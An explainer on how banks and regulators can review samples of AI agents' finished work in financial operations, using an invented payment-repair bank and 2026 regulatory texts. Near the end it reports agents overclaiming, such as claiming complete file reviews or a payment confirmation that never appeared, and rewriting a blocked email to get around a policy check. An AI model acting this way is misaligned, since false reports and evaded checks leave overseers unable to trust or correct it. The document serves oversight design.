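# Sampled Review of AI Agent Activity in Financial Operations

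## What sampled review is and where it fits among other controls

Sampled review is a control in which people read some of an AI agent's finished tasks, compare each one with a written checklist, and infer from the results how well the agent performs overall. An AI agent here means an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and uses software tools to act on other systems. Sampled review is useful to banks, insurers and payment firms because a busy agent finishes far more tasks than anyone has time to read.

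Financial firms already use agents of this sort, but still on a small scale. The New York bank BNY had more than 100 "digital employees" in October 2025, Axios reported in *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft, one of the bank's suppliers, puts the number at nearly 140 in *The making of a frontier firm*. Each has its own login, an entry in the staff directory and a human supervisor. Infor.pl's *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce*, a Polish news report, cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 26 systemically important banks, which found that agents make up no more than a tenth of the AI tools at 88% of them.

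### What an agent in financial operations does

Payment repair is a good first case because the task is narrow and the steps are easy to follow. A cross-border payment stops when its country code is missing or its address is malformed, and BNY's staff used to fix thousands of these a day by hand. The bank's agent now reads the address and calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" means the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person. Microsoft, which supplies the bank, reports that a validation that took five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Neither figure measures how often the agent makes mistakes.

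Other agents investigate possible financial crime. When a bank's monitoring software flags a transaction, someone has to gather the customer's history and decide whether the flag points to a real problem. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) describes an agent from FIS, a US supplier of banking software, that gathers this evidence, links each statement to its source record and recommends what to do. An analyst must confirm before any case closes. Lloyds Banking Group in Britain uses a group of cooperating agents on suspected debit-card fraud. They helped staff with more than 10,600 cases over 90 days, according to Infor.pl, and by the bank's own figures over 90% of the recommended outcomes were right. Up to about a thousand recommendations could still have been wrong, which is why the bank's specialists make the final decision.

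A third kind of work is correspondence. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails BNY to ask why a transfer has not settled, an agent reads the message, judges its urgency, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to check.

Before agents existed, banks automated some of this work with scripts. BNY tried software bots that repeated a fixed series of steps through each screen, but its staff spent so much effort maintaining them that the bots saved little. But scripts are easier to check because the same input gives the same output. A tester who has seen how a script handles one missing country code knows how it will handle the next. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents lack this property. The language model inside an agent generates its output partly by chance, so two attempts at the same task can involve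 different tool calls and end differently. An agent's behaviour can also shift over the months. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, notes that new tools or prompts can change what an agent does (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

An agent also differs from a model that only produces a score. A credit model takes data about an applicant and returns a number, or a yes or no, which the lender can later compare with whether the applicant repaid. Outcomes are a much poorer guide to an agent's work, because the steps matter as well as the result. A repaired payment may reach the right account even though the agent never ran the check required before its release. Anyone who looks only at where the money went would count that as a success, and wouldn't learn of the missing check until a payment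 went wrong because of it.

### The terms, and an invented example

Consider a bank with a payment-repair agent. The bank and all its figures are invented. The agent takes a stopped payment, finds the fault, corrects it and releases the payment, with a person's approval where the bank's rules call for one. In a four-week month it handles 12,000 payments:

| Payment size | Runs in the month (invented) | Share of all runs |
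|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 11,000 | 91.7% |
| $10,000 to $250,000 | 900 | 7.5% |
| Above $250,000 | 100 | 0.8% |

Each of these 12,000 is a *run*, one attempt by an agent at one task from start to finish. An *action* is a single operation within a run, such as querying a database or releasing a payment. The *log* is the record of the run, including its inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and times.

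Sampled review depends entirely on the log. Huo and colleagues use the word "trajectory" for much the same record, which includes the agent's written reasoning at each step, and they argue that many failures are visible nowhere else. A conventional program often throws an error at the point of failure, but an agent can misread an instruction in its first step, continue without reporting an error, and produce finished work that looks fine but is wrong. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can err in any of them, according to the consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

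The *checklist* is the written list of steps and conditions that every run of a given task must satisfy. The invented agent's checklist has ten items. A *deviation* is a checklist item that the agent skipped, did out of order or did wrongly. A *step failure* is a step that the agent attempted but did not complete, for example because a tool returned an error.

Reviewers can easily confuse deviations with step failures, which leads to miscounts. If the mapping service times out and the agent hands the payment to a person, as the checklist requires, the run contains a step failure but no deviation. If every tool responds correctly but the agent releases the payment before validating the country code, the run contains only a deviation, and ordinary technical monitoring will show a healthy system. A run contains both if the mapping service times out and the agent fills in a country anyway.

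If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each log (another invented figure), reading all 12,000 of the month's logs would take 2,000 hours, the full working time of twelve or thirteen people. BNY's staff needed five or six minutes to do a validation by hand, so a bank that read every log with care could easily spend more staff time checking its agent than it once spent doing the work.

### Four controls, by when they act

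Of the four controls on an agent, sampled review happens last. The other three act before the run ends, and each can stop something from going wrong.

**Limits built into the software** apply before the agent acts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the standards body MLCommons, lists many of them: credentials that open only the systems the task needs, explicit lists of permitted and prohibited actions, and caps on the value, number and speed of transactions. The firmest limit is to leave out a dangerous tool. In one of the draft's illustrations, a bank lets a payment-exceptions agent read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but the software blocks any attempt to move funds.

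A limit of this kind works at any hour without anyone's attention, but only if the bank has actually put it in place. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential also permits writing. Even a working limit does not ensure that a permitted action is the right one. If the invented agent may release payments under $10,000, the limit will not stop it from sending $9,000 to the wrong York.

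**Human approval** can catch that payment because a person looks at the particular case before the agent acts. The bank may ask for approval of each action, of a batch of actions, or at set checkpoints. It can also reserve approval for riskier cases. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance asks firms to set triggers for when an agent must seek approval. No one checks actions outside those triggers before they happen.

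The cases that do trigger human approval are not entirely safe either. Drawing on a long line of research into automation, Hsu and colleagues argue that people who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged, and then to approve by reflex. They propose classifying an agent by its approval records, regardless of its settings. If approvers accept everything without really looking, the bank should treat the agent as one that works without approval of each action.

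Analysts who review financial-crime flags could get into the habit of confirming recommendations without reading them. The Paypers cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of these flags are false positives, so an analyst who did this with every recommendation to close a case would probably be right most of the time.

A bank also cannot infer an error rate from its approval records alone. At Lloyds, the number of cases in which staff changed the agents' recommendation fell by 30%, which could mean that the agents improved or that staff checked less carefully. Approval records can also overstate errors. At BNY, reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's responses out of old working habits, although Microsoft says the responses were not wrong.

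**Automated alerts** act during the run. Software monitors the agent for signs of trouble, such as an unusual sequence of tool calls or a burst of activity, and warns a person or interrupts the run. These alerts concern the agent, unlike the flags on customers' transactions that some agents investigate. They can stop a bad run partway through, and the software can monitor all 12,000 runs at once, which no team of people could do.

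Its weakness is that it flags only what somebody thought to look for or what looks statistically odd, and wrong work often looks ordinary. The Financial Stability Board considers it very difficult to detect an agent's erroneous actions in real time, and suggests that doing so may in some cases require another AI system.

**Sampled review** happens on a schedule after runs have finished, so it can't prevent mistakes in the runs it covers. How much this matters depends on whether the action can be undone. Hsu and colleagues grade agents' actions this way: an internal case note is reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a transfer of funds is irreversible. A reviewer who finds a mistake three weeks later can correct a case note but can do little about a wire transfer. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on sampled review to protect any single large payment. In the invented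 example, one payment above $250,000 is worth more than 25 payments in the lowest band, and controls that act earlier have to protect it.

Of the four controls, only sampled review can show how often work that raised no alert was wrong. Suppose 300 of the 12,000 runs in the invented example raise an alert, and staff investigate them and find 60 with a real fault. The bank still knows almost nothing about the other 11,700. If 1% of those are faulty, there are 117 more bad runs that nobody has noticed, nearly twice as many as the alerts found. The alert figures would be the same if 5% were faulty, which would mean 585 unnoticed bad runs.

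To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to read a random sample of the runs that gave no sign of trouble. If each run has a known probability of selection, the share of faulty runs in the sample can be used to estimate the share among all 11,700. The estimate has a margin of error, and the sample can miss a rare fault entirely. Runs that look suspicious are often worth reading too, but a reviewer cannot estimate the overall share of faulty runs from them.

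A bank learns of some of its mistakes from returned payments and customer complaints. But complaints arrive only after harm, depend on someone noticing, and never concern a payment that arrived safely despite a skipped check. A more serious alternative to sampling is to have a second AI system read every log, which may be possible. The bank would still want to know how often that system is wrong, and the obvious way to find out is for people to read a sample of what it passed.

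Sampled review also helps the bank adjust its other controls. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake in runs that raised no alert, the bank can write an alert for it, require approval for that type of payment, or stop allowing the agent to take that action.

### Who does the reviewing

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence: the business unit that does the work, an independent risk and compliance function, and internal audit. A draft from the Financial Stability Board applies this division to AI. The business assesses outcomes, controls and risks for each use of AI. Risk and compliance keep a view across the whole institution and may make their own independent assessment. Internal audit gives assurance in proportion to what is at stake. How formal the arrangement is depends on the firm's size and complexity.

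The natural interpretation of sampled review is that the business unit that owns the agent reads most of the logs. Its staff know what a correct repair looks like, and they can act on a finding the same day. At BNY, the supervisor of each digital employee already reviews its output, and managers watch a live dashboard of volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. These metrics are useful, but none of them measures the share of approved work that was wrong.

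Leaving review to an agent's owner is a problem because the owner would like the agent to look good and may even have built it. The Financial Stability Board considers it essential to keep evaluation, testing, risk management and audit separate from development teams, which is harder when business staff make their own agents. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are doing so on its internal platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. In a bank like that, the people who know the task best can also be the ones whose work is under review.

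Risk and compliance can then re-read some of the runs that the business passed, to check whether they reach the same verdicts, and draw further runs of their own. They can also compare agents across departments and notice when the same fault appears in two places.

Internal audit examines the review itself, so it has less reason to read payment repairs in bulk. In the invented bank, an auditor would check whether all 12,000 runs had a chance of selection, including those that ended in an error or were handed to a person halfway through. The auditor would also read a few logs that both other groups had passed, and trace some recorded deviations to see whether anyone acted on them.

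## What financial authorities expect and what institutions report doing

Financial authorities want firms to keep monitoring an AI agent after launch, and some describe in detail what to look at. However, the main texts on AI that they issued in 2026 do not set a number of runs to review and leave the amount of checking to each firm. Older rules on checking people's work go further, and one sets a percentage.

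### Which texts cover agents

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance on quantitative models that had applied to US banks since 2011. The new guidance covers how to develop, validate and monitor a model, but it excludes agents and generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

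This exclusion can mean that the guidance covers only part of a process. A statistical model has often scored a transfer and flagged it as suspicious before an agent investigates it. The guidance applies to the model, which uses statistical theory to turn data into an estimate, but not to the agent.

The agencies still expected banks to control AI agents, using their existing risk management to decide how, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

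In November, the OCC addressed agents directly in a framework for its bank examiners. The framework's title refers to "Super Intelligence", the OCC's term for technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains. The term therefore covers an ordinary payment-repair agent. State supervisors had already produced their own framework through their national body, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). It singles out agents and AI from outside suppliers for closer scrutiny, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

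Outside the United States, the Financial Stability Board published its sound practices in draft in June and in final form in October. Four days later the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, published examples of good and poor practice with 20 short case studies. The FCA intends them to cover agents as well as older AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). In Singapore, the Monetary Authority began consulting in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines that cover agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework in January 2026, advising organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them.

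Unlike all of these, the European Union's AI Act is law. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, must monitor high-risk systems in line with the supplier's instructions and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. In finance, the high-risk uses are mainly judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes. The Act sets no sample size, and a payment-repair agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

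| Text | Date | Covers agents? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance on model risk | 17 April 2026 | No | Guidance without enforceable standards |
| CSBS framework | 16 September 2026 | Yes | Optional tool for state examiners |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Draft 10 June 2026, final 15 October 2026 | Yes | Voluntary |
| FCA's good and poor practice | 19 October 2026 | Yes | Illustrations of how to meet existing rules |
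| OCC framework | 4 November 2026 | Yes | Resource for federal examiners |
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties for the high-risk uses above | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Only in high-risk uses | Binding law |

### What authorities want firms to look at

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board suggests "regular, routinised assessment of specific actions or consequences" for agents, in addition to a review of output. For a payment-repair agent, these actions include looking up the address, validating the country code and releasing the payment, and someone has to open the log to assess them. The Board concedes that there is no settled way to measure an agent's performance and describes this as a live area of research.

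The draft also suggests that a firm might record, for each run, the agent's reasoning wherever it made a decision alone, the tools and data it used, and the final outcome, including whether the agent considered itself successful. Recording the agent's own assessment is useful because it can be wrong. If the invented agent noted that it had released a payment but the payment system has no record of one, a reviewer who compares the two will find the mistake.

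Access to data gets special attention. An agent might repair a payment correctly but query databases the task doesn't require or open more customer records than it needs. Reviewers are likely to miss this unless their checklist covers which records the agent may open.

The Board would also like firms to decide what counts as acceptable before they see any results, although it admits that this may be harder for agents. In sampled review, the main threshold is the *tolerable deviation rate*, the highest share of runs with a deviation that the bank will accept before it acts. Suppose the invented bank reads 200 runs and finds deviations in eight, or 4%. Leaving aside the margin of error, managers who set the rate at 2% beforehand now have to respond. If they hadn't set a rate, someone would be tempted to argue that 4% is normal for a new system.

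The OCC's framework also alerts US examiners that an AI system can take harmful actions while running normally in a technical sense, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The hypothetical agent that releases a payment before validating the country code is an example.

#### Monitoring has to keep up with changes

Banks traditionally validate a model before using it and periodically afterwards. The OCC doubts that this is enough for agents. According to Steptoe's summary of the framework, a check at a single point in time may fall short when outputs vary between attempts, or when a new model version, a new prompt or a supplier's modification changes the system's behaviour. Steptoe adds that giving an agent more authority or more access to customer information can materially change its risk, even if the bank leaves the underlying model unchanged.

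The FCA found that some firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed and that others had put governance in place only after deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The regulator wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agents. This could mean that a bank should stay confident in an agent only while the conditions under which it tested the agent still hold. A clean sample from March would then be weak evidence about an agent that received a new tool in April.

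#### Reviewers need time and authority

Several authorities insist that human oversight should be more than a formality. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject an action or halt the agent. The OCC is mainly concerned with people who approve actions or watch them as they happen, but the same requirements make sense for those who read logs afterwards. Capacity is the easiest to check. At ten minutes a log, the figure used for the invented bank, one person can read 48 logs in an eight-hour day without a break, so a reviewer assigned 200 a day can't read them all properly.

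The Financial Stability Board's draft proposes performance measures that reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, to keep them from approving by reflex. Measuring reviewers only by the number of logs they close would work against that aim.

The Board's draft keeps the firm and its staff accountable even where another AI does most of the monitoring. The OCC's framework also includes tests in which a language model judges another system's work. An *automated grader* is a program that checks logs against the checklist in this way.

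#### What changed in the final version

The Financial Stability Board strengthened its advice on agents between June and October. According to CNA, it cited comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks of the technology. The final text includes the new advice on approval triggers and describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses.

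The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Easy payments therefore belong in the sample, even after a long run of good results on hard ones. A manager who has watched a new colleague handle fifty difficult payments well can reasonably stop checking the easy ones, because a person who understands hard cases nearly always understands simple ones. That inference is riskier with an agent, which may handle an obscure South African address correctly and then fail on an ordinary British one because of an oddly placed line break.

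### How much checking, and whether to sample

Authorities broadly agree that riskier uses should get more checking. The OCC's framework has examiners weigh seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its output, and where the system came from. These factors help place each use in one of four tiers. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money, and Tier 4 is for tools that a person controls and that expose no customer or financial data.

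An agent's technical sophistication alone has little effect on its risk rating. A simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions might pose more risk than an advanced model that helps staff draft internal documents. The invented payment-repair agent would rank near the top of the scale because it releases some payments without approval, the money belongs to customers, and transfers are hard to recover. If the bank removed the agent's permission to release payments and had a person send each one, the agent would be less risky even with the same language model.

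The tiers do not specify how much review to do, and the OCC assigns no fixed controls to any of them. It suggests only that consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or more substantial audit and independent challenge. The National Law Review covers all six of the framework's topic groups and mentions no sampling of finished work.

The Financial Stability Board's draft comes closer. It suggests that people periodically review and spot-check the outputs of generative AI to confirm that they stay consistent over time, and it separately recommends regularly assessing an agent's specific actions. Together, these practices would be very like sampled review, but the draft does not combine them into a procedure, and it leaves the frequency and intensity of checks to each firm.

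"Spot-check" is also a loose term. A supervisor could do it by opening the ten most recent runs on a Friday afternoon or by picking ten runs at random from the whole month. Only the random sample lets the supervisor estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, because Friday's runs may differ from the rest and the supervisor may have picked a time when little was happening. A bank that adopts the Board's suggestion therefore has to decide how to choose the runs as well as how many to review.

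An example from the FCA uses sampling for a different purpose. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), one firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints and, before launch, tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The test showed that people could understand the letters, but not how many of the letters sent in the following months would be accurate.

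### Older rules that sample human work

Authorities had reasons to check large volumes of finished work long before AI. Fannie Mae, a US company that buys home loans from lenders, has long required them to re-examine some of their loans after closing. Each lender reviews a random sample, which is either 10% of its loans or a statistically calculated number. It also selects additional loans that show signs of risk, and sets a target for the share of loans with defects. These requirements bind lenders through their contracts with Fannie Mae.

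The arrangement closely resembles sampled review of an agent. In both, a person checks finished files against a written standard, using a random sample and a targeted one. A lender's target for defects serves the same purpose as a tolerable deviation rate.

At the invented bank, a 10% sample would be 1,200 runs a month. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 200 hours, a little more than one full-time reviewer could manage. The bank has only 100 payments above $250,000 a month, so the sample would include about ten of them, too few to conclude much about the largest payments. A 10% sample also works badly for small operations, because a bank with 120 runs a month would review only 12 and learn very little.

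Stockbrokers work under a more flexible rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, requires them to review their staff's correspondence with customers and certain internal messages. A firm can use a risk-based procedure, which may include random selection or a search for suspicious words, instead of reading every message. FINRA sets no general percentage of messages to review, but it can discipline a firm whose procedure is inadequate.

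FINRA is stricter about evidence that a review took place. The firm's records must identify who reviewed a message, which message they reviewed, when they reviewed it and what the firm did about any serious problem. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it. A bank could apply the same standard to its reviews of agent logs now. If its system marks a log as reviewed whenever someone clicks on it, the bank's figures will overstate how much has been checked.

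These rules were written for people, such as loan officers, who rarely all change their habits at once. A new prompt or model version, however, affects every later run of an agent. A monthly sample of an agent's runs could therefore easily include work from both before and after a sudden change to all of its work, which would rarely happen with a monthly sample of loan officers' work.

### How much force the texts have

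Most of the 2026 texts create no new obligations. The US agencies promised that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the April guidance, which has the same wording in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and the OCC's bulletin. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticize a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. A bank can therefore monitor a model in an unusual way, provided the method is adequate.

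The OCC tells banks that it does not expect them to assess themselves against its November framework, but it gives the framework to its examiners. Jones Day expects that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show how they approve, test, monitor and control their more consequential systems, with records of test results and incidents.

Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that by mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks detailed questions during routine examinations about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches, which stop an AI system at once. Some states are following. Alabama's banking department will use the CSBS AI framework in its scheduled examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*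 (2026). The department has told banks that the framework is neither a mandatory checklist nor a new reporting duty.

In the UK, the FCA relies on existing rules to govern AI. The examples it gives create no new expectations, and a firm with limited, closely supervised AI may reasonably conclude that some do not apply to it. But Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will expect more as firms give AI greater autonomy. Under the existing rules, firms remain responsible for what happens to their customers when AI does the work, and the FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. It also intends to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses.

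The Financial Stability Board cannot issue binding rules. It calls its practices a menu and says it does not intend them as an international standard. Its influence depends on whether national authorities and boards of directors adopt the practices, and the draft "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them.

This leaves a bank with a lot of freedom in how it conducts sampled review, and a duty to explain its choices. If an examiner asks the invented bank why it reads 300 runs a month, the bank cannot answer that the guidance told it to. It needs a written reason based on the fault it wants to detect and the consequences of missing it, and records showing that reviewers read the 300 runs.

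### What institutions report doing

AI agents with real authority are still uncommon. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 UK firms in 2026, and 105 answered the full set of questions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even including future plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as starting payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

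These figures describe the firms that took part and may not hold for the whole sector. An international survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found lower adoption, with 52% of financial respondents reporting active use of agents and 29% still at the pilot stage, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The 80% and 52% figures may differ because of different samples of firms or different definitions of an agent.

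This evidence suggests that the invented bank is unusual in letting its agent release payments under $10,000 without approval. At most firms, a person still makes the final decision. Sampled review is useful at those firms too, but there the reviewer reads a case that a colleague has already approved and checks whether the agent followed the checklist and whether the colleague should have approved the result.

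#### JPMorgan Chase's letter

The fullest statement by a single bank is JPMorgan Chase's response of 22 July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board's June draft. The forms of oversight it lists include sampling and testing, approval workflows, automated monitoring, alerts and review after the event. The bank says that for AI systems with a lower risk profile, "periodic human review or spot-checking may be appropriate", while higher-risk systems may need more continuous oversight.

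The letter gives no sample size, schedule or results. Much of it concerns what firms "should consider", and the bank describes a framework it is still building to support more advanced agents in the future. The bank also acknowledges that many practices for governing agents are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. The letter is therefore good evidence of how a very large bank thinks about the problem, but much weaker evidence of what its reviewers do day to day.

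JPMorgan Chase's division by risk is sensible for low-risk agents. If an agent only drafts internal notes, a monthly review of some of them may be enough. But high-risk agents need sampling as well as continuous monitoring, because the monitoring is mostly done by software, which misses the same problems as automated alerts. The letter allows this, since it does not limit sampling to low-risk systems.

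Some of the bank's other suggestions apply directly to a reviewer's work. It wants evaluation to cover key intermediate steps as well as the outcome, and records to show who authorised an important action and within what limits. It also asks whether an agent can recognise that something it depends on has failed, avoid endless retries and hand the task over. At the invented bank, if the mapping service timed out, the log should show a small number of attempts followed by a transfer to a person. Forty attempts in two minutes would indicate a problem with the agent even if the next attempt succeeded.

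JPMorgan Chase also recommends that authorities publish illustrative practices and avoid fixed technical requirements, so that firms can adapt their controls as the technology changes. This has some merit while the practice is so new, since an early rule could lock in a bad sample size for years. The drawback is that outsiders cannot compare banks. If one bank reads 2% of its agent's runs and another reads 20%, and neither publishes the figure, neither can easily find out that it is unusual.

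AI systems can be harder for a bank to review when they come from outside suppliers. Such suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems that UK firms reported, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin. JPMorgan Chase warns that a firm may depend on its supplier for the information it needs to evaluate a system, and asks authorities to set minimum expectations for suppliers. The OCC holds the bank responsible even when a supplier provides the system. Before a bank signs a contract for an agent, it should therefore find out whether the supplier will provide complete logs, because reviewers can't check steps that are missing from them.

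#### Case studies mostly describe the period before launch

One of the case studies from real firms in the Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the older method. In tests it did not do so consistently, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the model and kept the older method.

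This is a useful example of a bank acting on an unwelcome result, but it concerns a trading model before deployment. Two of the FCA's examples, the test of complaint letters and a firm's independent ethics panel for reviewing proposed uses of AI, also concern checks before launch. None of these accounts would help a bank decide how many of an agent's finished runs to read.

Firms have a reason to describe their pre-launch tests, which make them look careful and end with a decision on whether to go live. Publishing the results of a monthly review would mean telling customers and the supervisor, among others, how often the agent was wrong. Some firms may well have detailed sampling plans they haven't published. Until a few of them do, a bank designing a review will find better numerical precedents in mortgage lending than in AI.

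### A proposal for deciding when old results expire

The MLCommons working draft by Hsu and colleagues proposes a standard description of an agent, called an Agent Reliability Profile, so that people can tell what a test result applies to. The official texts mostly lack such a standard, and no authority requires the profile.

The profile includes a tier for the agent's autonomy, which is how far it can go without a person's agreement. It also classifies the agent's possible actions by what they do and how easily someone can undo them. The autonomy tier and the action classes vary independently, so an agent could work with complete freedom but only write internal notes, or it could need a signature for every step and still handle irreversible transfers.

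The invented bank's profile would show that one agent needs two kinds of treatment. The agent both corrects and releases payments below $10,000. When the bank's rules require approval, the agent corrects the payment and a person approves the release. A single label, either "autonomous" or "supervised", would be wrong for part of the agent's work, so the bank would do better to report review results separately for the two groups of payments.

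The profile also becomes invalid after a material change to the agent. This rule accounts for the fact that an agent, unlike a hundred loan officers, can change overnight. Suppose the invented bank installs a new model version halfway through the month, with 6,000 runs before the change and 6,000 after. Before the change, 1% of runs contain a deviation, and afterwards 5% do. A random sample from the whole month would suggest a rate of about 3%. That would understate the new version's deviation rate, and a manager with a tolerable rate of 4% might see no reason to act.

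Under the profile's rule, the bank would start a new count on the day of the change and draw a fresh sample from later runs. It would have to decide which changes count as material. A new model version or permission to release larger payments surely would, and a corrected spelling mistake in a prompt probably would not, although small differences in wording can alter a language model's output more than one would expect. If the definition is too strict, the bank will restart the count so often that it never gathers enough runs to conclude anything, but if it is too lax, the bank may rely on results from before the agent materially changed. A reasonable compromise is to record the date and time of every change, so that reviewers can at least compare the runs before and after it.

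## Preparing the log and the checklist

A reviewer may open a log weeks after the run, when the bank has already replaced the model or rewritten the agent's instructions. The log therefore has to contain enough for the reviewer to reconstruct the run without asking anyone. Preparing the checklist at the same time makes sense because a reviewer cannot mark an item without the relevant evidence in the log.

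### What the log must contain

The log should start with the agent's inputs. In payment repair, these are the stopped payment, the agent's standing instructions and anything else the software passed to the language model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system that stores the complete text assembled before each call to the model, so researchers don't have to guess the agent's inputs from its output. If the agent in our example sends a payment to the wrong York, reviewers can use a record like this to tell whether it misread a correct address or received a wrong one.

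Each tool call in the log needs its arguments (the values the agent passed to the tool) and its result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits both the query and the data that came back, and describes such an action as covered but not recoverable. An entry that reads only "sanctions screening completed" has the same defect, because a reviewer can't tell whether the agent screened the old details or the corrected ones. If the log format has no field for arguments, reviewers can't answer that question for any of the 12,000 runs.

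Blocked and failed attempts belong in the log too. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent reads customer records and tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent had no emails blocked or rewrote a blocked one to get around the check.

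For approvals, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a body that publishes software security standards, that the log include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the decision. The parameters matter because, as Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an approval must cover the exact details of the action that followed. If a manager approves $300,000 to one account and the agent then changes the account number, the approval in the log is genuine but doesn't cover the payment that left the bank. Even a complete record can't show what the manager understood when approving the payment.

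The log should also record the versions of the model, the instructions and the tools. The system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the model the researcher requested and the model the provider reported, because the same name may not always refer to the same model. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the version of the policy that permitted the tool call. A bank should record the version of its checklist as well. Otherwise, a reviewer in April might fail a March run for missing a step that the bank added after the run.

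Finally, the log has to identify who acted. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* says firms should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software. An agent may have its own identity, represent a particular person or work through a privileged system account. The log should record which of these applied and who started the run. If the invented agent shared a login with the payments team, nobody could tell from the payment system alone who had released a payment.

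A log this detailed is full of names, addresses and account numbers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a log becomes a valuable target, and suggests encrypting selected fields and limiting access by purpose. For example, a reviewer judging a corrected address needs to see it, but someone only counting failed tool calls does not.

### Why the agent's own summary is not evidence

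Many agents finish by summarising what they did. A reviewer with fifty logs will be tempted to read the summary first and perhaps skip the rest of the log.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far such summaries can be trusted. They asked agents built on twelve language models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the record of tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The test was lenient, since seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. The researchers did not pressure the agents to lie, and all the files would have fitted within the amount of text each model could process at once.

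These agents were reviewing documents and code, so a bank can't assume the same percentages for payment repair. But the problem also occurs outside file reviews. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through, although no such message had appeared. The agent then created calendar entries for the supposed booking.

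Reviewers should treat the agent's summary and written reasoning as claims to check against the tool calls. "I will now check for duplicates" records only an intention, so reviewers should look for a search request and its result as evidence of the check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that any record using the word "verified" should name who or what did the verifying and on what evidence.

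### Choosing what counts as one item

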